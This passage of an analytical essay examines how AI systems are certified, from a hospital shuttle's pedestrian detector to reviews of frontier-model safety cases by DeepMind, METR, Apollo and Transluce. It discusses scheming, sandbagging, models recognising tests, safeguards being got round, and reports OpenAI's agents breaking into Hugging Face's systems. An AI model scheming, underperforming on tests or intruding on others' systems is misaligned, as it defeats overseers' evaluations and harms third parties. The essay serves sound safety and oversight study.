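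Some learning systems avoid this difficulty. A manufacturer might replace an aircraft's fuel-management program with a trained network that needs less computing power. Engineers already know how a fuel system should behave, so they can specify the network's task and test the network against that specification. Goodloe recommends concentrating on systems of this kind. Perception systems have no older program from which engineers could take a specification.

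### What 30,000 clean encounters show

Without a specification to prove things against, the shuttle's developer depends on statistics. Suppose the detector misses a fraction *p* of pedestrians. The chance that it gets through *n* independent encounters without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95 per cent confidence, we set this chance to 5 per cent:

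(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

For 30,000 encounters the limit is 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000, which is why the shuttle's evidence only just supports its claim.

Whether 1 in 10,000 is good enough depends on the route. Suppose the shuttle meets 200 pedestrians a day, which makes 7.3 million encounters in 100 years. A detector that missed 1 in 10,000 would miss 730 people. If one miss in a hundred led to a serious injury, about seven people would be seriously hurt, whereas the top claim allowed for one. The developer would need a miss rate of about 1 in 73,000, and about 220,000 clean encounters to support it. (All these figures are invented.)

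The arithmetic also assumes that the recordings resemble a random sample of what the detector will encounter on the route. Suppose 2 per cent of the recorded pedestrians, or 600 people, used wheelchairs. Detecting all 600 supports only the claim that the miss rate for that group is below 1 in 200. If the detector missed 1 wheelchair user in 200 and nobody else, its overall miss rate among pedestrians like those recorded would be 1 in 10,000, as the developer claims. Outside a rehabilitation clinic where half the pedestrians use wheelchairs, it would be 1 in 400.

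A reviewer can compare the recordings with the route by time of day, weather or the number of wheelchairs only if someone has noted these things. If nobody recorded whether people were carrying umbrellas, no statistical test can reveal a difference, so the reviewer has to think of umbrellas and then decide whether they matter to a camera. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, make the same point about ordinary programs. Tests predict reliability only if the test cases are statistically representative of use, and engineers had no method for converting a program's reliability in one environment into its reliability in another.

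Even a perfect sample can go out of date, because the system can change how people behave around it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues mention in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that human drivers may become more aggressive around driverless cars once they are used to them. On the hospital campus, porters who learn that the shuttle always stops may start stepping out in front of it.

### One failure in a billion hours

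Testing before use cannot practically show that a system is as reliable as regulators expect airliners to be. A system that fails at a constant rate λ per hour has a chance of e^(−λ*t*) of running for *t* hours without failing. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives *t* ≈ 3/λ. To show a rate of at most one failure in a billion hours at 95 per cent confidence, engineers would need three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

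The earlier figure of 115,000 years, or one billion hours, is lower because it gives only an even chance and not 95 per cent confidence. Littlewood and Strigini derive it for an observer with no prior opinion. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, such an observer should give this probability to a further *t* hours without one:

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

The probability is one half when *t* equals *t*₀. The difference between the two figures does not matter in practice, because nobody can run either test.

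Finding and fixing faults brings smaller and smaller gains. Littlewood and Strigini report that between the 40th and 130th failures of a command and control system in testing, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Testing tends to reveal the faults that cause the most failures first, and the rest may hardly ever show. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Developers of driverless vehicles face a similar problem, because the situations that remain after years of correction are rare.

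A good record with earlier products gives only limited assurance about a new one. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, which leaves about an 8 per cent chance of failure. The calculation also assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure that similarity.

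If engineers have good reason to think that a piece of conventional software has no critical faults, they can draw more confidence from a test without failures. The shuttle's developer cannot argue this way about the detector, because everyone expects a learned detector to miss a person eventually.

Standards writers have not resolved the problem. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, but acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

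Road vehicles are an easier case because people tolerate more accidents on roads than in the air. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that 275 million miles without a death would show, at 95 per cent confidence, that driverless cars were no deadlier than American drivers. Driverless taxi fleets have since driven roughly that far. But companies collected most of this evidence after putting the cars on public roads, and they kept changing the software as they collected it.

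### What proofs about neural networks cover

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once, so it seems to offer a way round sampling. For a network that computes *y* = *f*(*x*), a set of inputs *D* and a desired property φ, the verifier tries to show that

∀*x* ∈ *D*. *y* = *f*(*x*) ⇒ φ(*x*, *y*)

In words, whenever the input belongs to *D*, the output has the property. One method turns this into a large set of constraints and has a program search for an input in *D* whose output lacks the property. If the program proves that none exists, the property holds. Another method, abstract interpretation, computes a range that contains every possible output. If the whole range is acceptable, the property holds. If part of it is not, the property may still hold, because the range may include values the network never produces.

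These methods have had some success with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published proofs that most of the 45 small networks that computed its advice would never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was a short distance ahead and flying towards the unmanned one. Each network had five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed, so the researchers could define the dangerous situation in those terms.

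A camera gives the shuttle's detector millions of brightness values, and nobody can describe a pedestrian in those terms. Researchers therefore often settle for proving local robustness, which shows that a label stays the same when the picture changes slightly, but not that the label is correct. Goodloe cites strong evidence that a network can be robust or accurate but not both, though other researchers dispute that this conflict is unavoidable.

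Local robustness also covers few of the differences that matter on the route. Even if the developer proved it for all 30,000 recorded encounters, each proof would apply only to pictures almost indistinguishable from the recorded one. The next person to cross will be in a different place, with different clothes and a different shadow, so the picture will be far outside the range of the proofs. Verification tools can now handle much larger networks than those for ACAS Xu, but a proof covering all pedestrians would still require a definition of a pedestrian, which the tools don't provide.

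### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues think that proofs can do much more. Their programme, "guaranteed safe AI", is the most serious challenge to the view that certification must rest mainly on judgement. It requires three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines mathematically which effects are acceptable;
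- a verifier, which produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The certificate can be a proof that the system will never break the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it will. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that testing alone can give such assurance. People who attack a system to find its weaknesses may miss some, and a capable system might behave well only when it recognises a test. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the rate fell below 0.4 per cent as engineers understood structures better.

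Their case against testing is strong and, if anything, they understate it. They say that a car that has driven a million miles safely "probably" fails less than once in a million miles. But a car that fails once in a million miles on average would still have a 37 per cent chance of driving that far without a failure.

The main objection is that somebody has to accept the world model. Under the definition of guaranteed safe AI, the model should cover every potential future effect that bears on the specification. For the shuttle, this is much like claiming that the hazard list is complete. If the model leaves out ambulances, the verifier can issue a certificate that is valid under the model, even if the shuttle would drive into an ambulance.

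Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model should be cautious where possible, allowing for more than will actually happen. If the shuttle travels at 20 km/h, reacts in half a second and brakes at 3 metres per second squared, it stops in about 2.4 seconds, after 7.9 metres. The modeller could assume that a pedestrian may emerge from behind any obstacle at 2 metres per second, the speed of an adult walking. The pedestrian could then cover 4.7 metres before the shuttle stopped, so the shuttle would have to slow down wherever it could not see that far to either side. If the model allowed for a child running at 5 metres per second, the distance would be 11.8 metres, and the shuttle would have to travel very slowly along most of the route. The cautious assumption spares the modeller from predicting what each pedestrian will do, but somebody still has to choose which speed to assume.

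This reply also assumes that the shuttle can see who is there. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety as a priority and illustrates the problem with a physicist, who could typically write a program to steer a rocket but not one to recognise their own mother. It adds that trustworthy world models "remain challenging to construct".

AI may help to build the models, but a recent experiment shows why people would need to check them. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) tested how well language models write formal models of games and of more open-ended situations. Of 135 game models, 134 passed the mechanical checks, but only 28 exactly matched the reference model. The language models tended to invent structure in the games, and most left out things that belonged in the open-ended situations. An invented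 option or a missing party changes the quantity that the safety calculation is about, and a correct planner cannot make up for it. The reference models also reflect somebody's choices, so a mismatch is not always an error, but passing the mechanical checks showed very little about whether a model described its subject correctly.

After surveying 163 works, Yu (2026) concludes in *Towards Safe World Models* that good predictions are not enough either. A model could predict the movements of nearly every pedestrian but fail for the few who turn round suddenly. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues, more hopefully, that a system could learn a world model that can be formally analysed, and cites work in which researchers could measure the error of a simplified model. That would help reviewers considerably, although an error measured in one set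 of conditions may be larger in another.

If the programme succeeded, reviewers could criticise an explicit model instead of an opaque network, and many experts could examine a model that many developers used. That would be a large improvement, but certification would still depend on human judgement. Dalrymple and colleagues do not claim otherwise, and they say that the limits on risk should ideally come from "collective deliberation".

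### Guarding the learned component

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) regard guaranteed safe AI as speculative. They start from the traditional rule that engineers should understand a critical component's behaviour almost completely, but they think this is infeasible for learned components. So they would design the system to need as little trust in those components as possible, by surrounding them with simpler "guards", some of which engineers can build and assure by conventional methods. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they argue that assurance should aim at "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI".

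For example, a learned program might choose the shuttle's speed while a short conventional program prevents it from exceeding 20 km/h. A second conventional program could stop the shuttle if it left the approved route. Engineers can specify both guards precisely, test them thoroughly and perhaps prove them correct. Reviewers then have much less need to understand how the learned program chooses a speed.

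The pedestrian detector is harder to guard, because a guard that protects pedestrians also has to find them. The developer could fit a laser sensor that stops the shuttle whenever a solid object is within a certain distance ahead. Detecting a solid object is simpler than recognising a person, and needs no training. The shuttle would also stop for cardboard boxes, which may be tolerable on a campus at 20 km/h. A car on a motorway cannot brake for every object that might be solid, so Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some guards will need machine learning too. They suggest relying on several different methods of perception and limiting each to a very narrow set of conditions.

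Multiplying the failure rates of such methods gives the chance that they all fail together only if their failures are independent. For example, if two detectors each miss 1 pedestrian in 10,000, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same person once in 100 million. Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar calculation for a car with several kinds of sensor, and state that it requires independence. Littlewood and Strigini explain why independence is unlikely, even when separate teams build two versions of a system. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, the other is more likely to fail on it too.

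Suppose 1 per cent of pedestrians are hard to see, perhaps because they wear dark clothes at dusk, and each detector misses 1 in 100 of these and nobody else. Each detector then misses 1 in 10,000 pedestrians overall. But both will miss the same person once in a million encounters, a hundred times as often as multiplying their overall miss rates implies. The second detector is still very useful, but a reviewer has to ask what would make both fail, because their separate miss rates don't show this.

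Littlewood and Strigini also recommended designing the surroundings so that the software doesn't have to be extremely reliable. They cite British nuclear guidance under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good the evidence. For the shuttle, the hospital could put up a fence or lower the speed limit. These measures are fairly cheap, and a reviewer can check them by walking the route.

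### Judgement in the standards and rules

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, sets out one of the best-known methods for building a safety case around a learned component. It divides the work into six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces part of the argument, and a developer who finds a problem at one stage may have to return to an earlier one.

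AMLAS shows where people have to use judgement. One of its examples starts with the requirement that a car 50 metres from a crossing should identify pedestrians on or near the crossing and locate them correctly. The developer then has to turn this into something a network can learn and a test can measure. In the example, each box the detector draws around a pedestrian should be at most 10 per cent larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would contain the person. Someone has to judge whether 10 per cent is the right margin. They also have to notice that a detector that drew no boxes would meet this requirement, so the safety case needs a separate requirement for missed pedestrians.

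The method covers only the learned component, and its argument assumes that the requirements passed down from the whole system are correct. The limits on risk also come from outside the method. Hawkins and colleagues say they can be based on the performance of an existing system, on standards, or on the views of experts and users, including their personal experience. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) makes people's acceptance part of its definition of an assurance claim, in which the relevant stakeholders must have sufficient confidence.

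Aviation authorities have moved slowly. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published detailed guidance on machine learning in 2024, under the name "learning assurance", and opened consultation on its first formal proposal in November 2025. EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which the system will operate and to show that their data cover them adequately. The FAA's 2024 roadmap favours gradual introduction, starting with lower-risk uses. Both authorities still require the applicant to justify the system to them, so someone at the authority has to decide whether the data are adequate.

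For road vehicles, UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, now in its third edition. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment, and lists many things developers should consider, but it does not set a pass mark for driving performance. ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and also calls for an argument that the AI is safe enough. It is a "publicly available specification", a provisional standard that experts can revise as they learn more. Both documents help reviewers spot omissions, but reviewers must still judge whether the safety argument is good enough.

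On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles. Manufacturers must run a safety management system and show through a safety case that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules also require tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and monitoring once the vehicles are in use, as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes. electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), published in July, reported that the rules would enter into force in about a month.

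Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the UN forum's draft, points out that the draft relied on a safety case rather than a single measure of performance. That was probably wise, given how much any such measure would depend on where and when the vehicles drove. But somebody then has to decide what "unreasonable" means for each vehicle.

Who decides whether to accept a safety case depends on the country. The forum adopted two versions of the rules under separate international agreements. Under one, a national approval authority examines a vehicle before sale, and other member countries recognise the approval. The United States has joined only the other agreement, and its manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards. The same safety case could therefore be officially reviewed before sale in Germany but not in the United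 States.

Even these rules may not fit the hospital shuttle well. Expert groups advising the forum concluded that urban shuttles and delivery robots might need their own vehicle category in future, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules but called them a beginning, not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

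The European Union's AI Act covers many uses of AI, but road vehicles and aircraft remain mostly under their own EU legislation. Before a provider can sell a system that the Act classes as high-risk, it must carry out a "conformity assessment" to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, although these duties do not apply yet. For most of the sensitive uses on the Act's list, such as sorting job applications, providers do this assessment themselves. Some biometric systems must go to an independent "notified body" unless the provider follows the official technical standards. The Act therefore adds less independent judgement than the term "conformity assessment" might suggest, and it gives the committees that write the technical standards a good deal of influence.

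### When the detector changes

All these approvals apply to a particular version of a system. Suppose the shuttle's developer adds 5,000 pictures of people with umbrellas and retrains the detector. In conventional software, engineers can often show that a correction affects only a few parts. Retraining can change every number in the network, so a detector that now detects people with umbrellas might have become worse at detecting wheelchairs.

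Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a bad correction could do unlimited harm even in an ordinary program. The only way they saw to regain full confidence was to run the corrected program for a long time without a failure. At 200 pedestrians a day, the shuttle would need 150 days to collect another 30,000 clean encounters. If the developer retrained the detector every month, each version would be replaced before its test on the route was finished.

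The developer can test much faster by playing the old recordings to the new detector. This should catch many mistakes, but the recordings lose value with repeated use. Suppose the developer trains 20 versions, each of which misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 on average. Any one of them has a 5 per cent chance of getting through all 30,000 encounters without a miss. If their errors are independent, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will do so, and the developer will choose that one. A reviewer who sees only that version's result will think the evidence is much stronger than it is. To prevent this, an independent organisation could keep a set of recordings secret and limit how often the developer may use it.

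Regulators also have to decide which changes need a new approval. Requiring one for every change would discourage developers from correcting faults, while requiring none would let them replace the system the reviewers had accepted. UN Regulation No. 156, on software updates in vehicles, requires the manufacturer to assess whether an update affects anything covered by an existing approval and to return to the authority if it does. The manufacturer therefore makes the first judgement about its own update. This is sensible for a new map display but worrying for a retrained detector, because the manufacturer may not know the side effects of retraining.

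American medical regulators let a manufacturer seek advance approval for changes. The Food and Drug Administration's guidance of December 2024 describes a "predetermined change control plan", which lists the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely effects on safety. If the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Similarly, the EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment for a substantial modification, but a change that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment does not count as one.

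Under such a plan, the shuttle's developer could retrain the detector on new weather conditions if the new version then passed a secret test with at least 600 wheelchair users. Before seeing any new version, the reviewers would have to judge whether that test would reveal the harm a bad one could do. This is harder than judging one detector, but they can do it without the time pressure of an urgent update. The plan would not cover extending the route to a road with cyclists.

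The FAA's roadmap distinguishes between "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, and "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. The shuttle's detector is learned AI between updates. Reviewers could not examine each version of a detector that adjusted itself every night, so they would have to approve limits on how it could change.

Other proposals treat certification as a continuing process. In 2015 Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed "dynamic safety cases", in which operating data would update confidence in each claim and show when the argument needed revision. In *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2023), Georgios Bakirtzis and colleagues suggest that regulators approve particular uses in particular contexts, then add or withdraw permissions as evidence comes in. The hospital might first allow the shuttle to run at 10 km/h in daylight with an attendant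 on board. After six months without a missed pedestrian, it could allow 20 km/h, and later remove the attendant.

Starting small limits the harm if the safety case is wrong, and produces recordings from the route itself. But six months without incident in daylight is weak evidence of safety on winter evenings, so each extension requires a new judgement about how far the old evidence applies. The attendant may also have prevented accidents without anyone recording it. If monitoring shows that the shuttle failed to detect two pedestrians in a week, someone has to decide whether to stop it. The hospital should choose that person beforehand, and should not leave the decision to the developer, which would have to report bad news about its own product.

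## Who reviews and accepts safety cases for frontier AI models

The hospital can settle in advance who may stop its shuttle, but it is much less clear who may stop a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) made an influential proposal that a developer set out the scope, safety objective, argument and evidence of its case, and that reviewers examine the case before a major decision such as a release. It said that companies could use safety cases to regulate themselves, and that governments could also require them.

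Those two uses give different parties the power to accept a case. A company that regulates itself both writes the case and decides whether to accept it. If a government requires the case, an authority can reject it, as NOPSEMA can reject an offshore operator's. The proposal is compatible with both uses, so it doesn't specify who has the authority to accept a case. In practice, developers have mostly kept that authority, although outsiders have begun to review some cases.

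### An outside review of DeepMind's case

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the company's most capable models. They argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by "scheming", or covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues reviewed the case from outside in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), using Assurance 2.0. Bloomfield helped create Assurance 2.0, so the review is not an independent test of the method.

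In simplified form, DeepMind's argument was:

*H* IMPLIES (*S* AND *A*)

NOT *S* OR NOT *A*

Therefore NOT *H*

*H* means that the model could cause severe harm if it were misaligned, or had aims its developers did not intend. *S* means that it can act as stealthily as the most skilled humans. *A* means that it has basic "situational awareness", roughly an understanding of what it is and where it is running. DeepMind supported the first line with published research and its own analysis of threats, and the second with tests on which the model did poorly. The conclusion follows from these premises even if the model lacks only one of the two abilities. A reviewer still has to ask whether the premises are true and what their terms mean.

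Six people carried out the review, each working about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Between them they knew safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its top claim before the project and was able to comment on a draft near the end.

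After some background reading, each reviewer read the case alone and wrote down any doubts. The team then examined the case's scope and purpose and checked its logic. Two members took one branch each and criticised each other's work. The team also drew up its own model of the system and developed four scenarios in which an AI model used inside the company could lead to severe harm. They weighed the evidence and wrote three "counter-cases", which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify deployment. Throughout, they followed Leveson's advice to counter an author's bias by trying to show that the system was unsafe.

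The team could not establish whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it only as research. The case covered "internal deployment", but they could not tell whether this meant DeepMind or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees. They also could not tell whether the "AI model" included the tools and long-term memory that staff might connect to it. A safety case for the shuttle that left out its route would have a similar gap.

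DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the case either. In a separate paper, its researchers had written that society, not the company, should decide whether a given harm is severe. Barrett and colleagues replied that society had reached no consensus, so the developer had to say what scale of harm its case covered. To continue, they defined severe harm themselves as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They based this definition on New York's law on frontier AI and a British government scale for assessing risks.

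A company has no special right to decide how much harm other people should tolerate. But the claim that a model cannot cause severe harm has no definite meaning until someone defines "severe harm", and the definition can determine whether the claim is true.

The reviewers' best counterexample depends on how severe harm is defined. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. Nobody had acted stealthily, so Barrett and colleagues concluded that severe harm does not require top human-level stealth. The crash was severe by their definition, but it may not have been by DeepMind's vaguer one, which required an incident to "significantly harm humanity". The reviewers' other main example, a trading error that cost the American firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012,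 falls below even their own threshold.

DeepMind's top claim was that the model could not cause severe harm "even if it was misaligned", with no mention of scheming. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen this broad wording on purpose. The wording weakens a reply DeepMind could make, that both incidents were accidents and so fall outside a case about scheming. The reviewers also found that DeepMind supported a related premise, that human employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, with one short paragraph of analogy.

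For both stealth and situational awareness, the reviewers asked whether DeepMind's tests measured the ability, whether Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly did badly on them, and how far the result would carry over to real use. They graded the evidence in words because they thought the probabilities behind a numerical confirmation measure were too subjective. They found moderate support for the claim that the model did not reliably show top human-level stealth on the tests, but only weak support for the claim that matters for safety, that it lacked such stealth in deployment. They reached the same verdict on situational awareness.

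The shuttle's developer faces the same gap between its recordings and the route, but a capable AI model, unlike a pedestrian detector, might do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Barrett and colleagues object that DeepMind gave no proof that Gemini had not done this, though probably no one could have met that demanding standard in 2025. Their stronger objection is that tests of a model's outward behaviour cannot by themselves justify a decision with such high stakes.

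The review also appeared late, in April 2026, eleven months after DeepMind published a case that it expected to cover the model's immediate successors for about four months. Meanwhile, developers were working to improve planning and awareness of context because these skills make models more useful, but the same skills could undermine the case. The review covered only the first round of what could be a longer exchange. A reviewer who wanted to influence a release would have to start much earlier or work much faster, and Barrett and colleagues leave open whether a faster review is possible.

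A review that took less work might have found many of the same problems. Looking back, the team saw that their doubts from the first reading, once pooled, already included many of their later concerns. The more experienced members had found more. With closer contact, the team could have sent the case back early and asked for what was missing. They also never developed some points they had noted at the start, such as DeepMind's assumption that a model either can scheme or cannot, with nothing in between. Without a second team using another method, nobody can say how much Assurance 2.0 added beyond what six careful readers would have found without it.

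Barrett and colleagues praise DeepMind for publishing a safety case explicit enough to criticise, and say that its gaps reflect the state of the field. They also worry that public criticism could discourage other developers from publishing. That risk is real, because a company can avoid such criticism by not publishing its safety case.

### Reviews with the developer's help

METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has worked more closely with developers. In October 2025, it reviewed a pilot report by Anthropic on the risk that Anthropic's models might commit sabotage. In March 2026, it reviewed another such report, on Claude Opus 4.6. Barrett and colleagues call this the closest work to their own but note, among other differences, that they had more limited engagement with the developer.

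In both reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it questioned parts of the reasoning. One of its concerns in the second review was that the model might have recognised some tests as tests, which would make its good behaviour less informative.

METR's verdicts were more favourable than the one on DeepMind's case, but this does not show that access makes reviewers lenient. Anthropic had claimed a very low risk, while DeepMind's top claim was that its model "could not" cause severe harm, which is much harder to support. A reviewer who can ask the developer questions can also resolve doubts that an outsider cannot. Still, a reviewer who will need the developer's cooperation again has some reason not to offend it.

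Payment is a smaller problem in frontier AI than in aviation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that the organisation accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, the latest of which, in September 2026, concerned Claude Opus 5.5. But much of the work depends on companies providing access and free use of their models.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies shared their most capable internal models, including "raw chains of thought", the unedited text in which a model works through a problem. They also shared unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which unpublished information could appear in the public report. METR assessed companies rather than particular models and designed the exercise to be repeated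 periodically. This approach is suitable because a company may use a powerful model internally long before releasing it.

An outsider can also check a developer's methods without repeating its tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* gives the example of gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI had retrained versions of the models to estimate the worst that a malicious user could do with them. Repeating this would have taken a lot of computing, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results and make recommendations. Reviewers who work this way still rely on experiments that the developer ran.

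### OpenAI's own decision and its outside assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI described safety cases for training as an "aspirational north star", which is well short of a commitment to have one before each training run. By November, it was referring to "our safety cases" as existing documents and had agreed to show some of them to outsiders.

OpenAI decides internally whether to go ahead with a model. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards the model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that has reached the framework's "High" level of capability until people at the company judge that safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical"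 level, the same requirement applies during development.

Pressure for outside scrutiny grew after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with an employee's access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

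| Assessor | Subject | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access; a second assessment, on monitoring, still needs an agreed scope |
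| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said it would give assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff, depending on what each evaluation needs.

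Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, sets out the terms of its access in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, along with selected tests, many records of earlier runs and safety case documentation. Transluce may ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve each Transluce staff member who takes part.

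Transluce controls the conclusions of its report, but OpenAI sees the report first and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. If the removals meaningfully affected the conclusions, Transluce can say so. The Safety and Security Committee receives the full version, including the findings on unreleased models. Transluce can take disputes about access or redaction directly to the committee.

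Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has similar rights. Thezvi's newsletter *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo treats this right to explain the limits of its work as essential.

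The right is useful because if Apollo reported that OpenAI's monitors worked well but added that it could not discuss tests on two models, readers would know not to assume that the monitors worked on every model. Readers still could not check Apollo's conclusion, and would have to trust either Apollo or the board committee that saw the evidence.

### The dispute over independence

Critics responded within days. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the research teams and chooses which staff they may speak to. It argues that a truly independent investigation would not give the company the final say over so much of what assessors can examine. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which OpenAI denies. The lawsuit is a reason for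 caution, but the assessors' own announcements support the article's account of several of the terms.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read staff messages on Slack. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees point out what an assessor has missed. The Nimrod and 737 MAX cases support her view, since in both, people inside an organisation knew things that the official reviewers did not.

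METR's work is also narrower than METR wanted. In October it proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, with nearly the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive". Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, called it extremely narrow, though he thought the four collaborations were reasonable as a first step.

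Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also see the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says that in his last week there he saw outside assessors negotiating over small improvements in access, and that nobody could explain why they had to after such a public commitment. According to thezvi, the stated reason for the dismissals involved improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, remaining employees may now be more careful about what they tell assessors.

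In defence of the programme, Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, told NPR that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Gaby Raila, a spokesperson, said that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships over time. The company also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

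The critics are right that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Transluce says that its own access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Some of the restrictions are still reasonable, because a company that holds valuable model weights has good reason to check outsiders for security risks and conflicts of interest. Control over which employees the assessors can talk to is harder to defend, because an assessor looking for a hidden problem cannot know in advance who is aware of it.

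The assessors also differ in how independent they are. thezvi thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, because it will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may well make the models safer, but that is different from telling the public whether OpenAI's safety case is sound.

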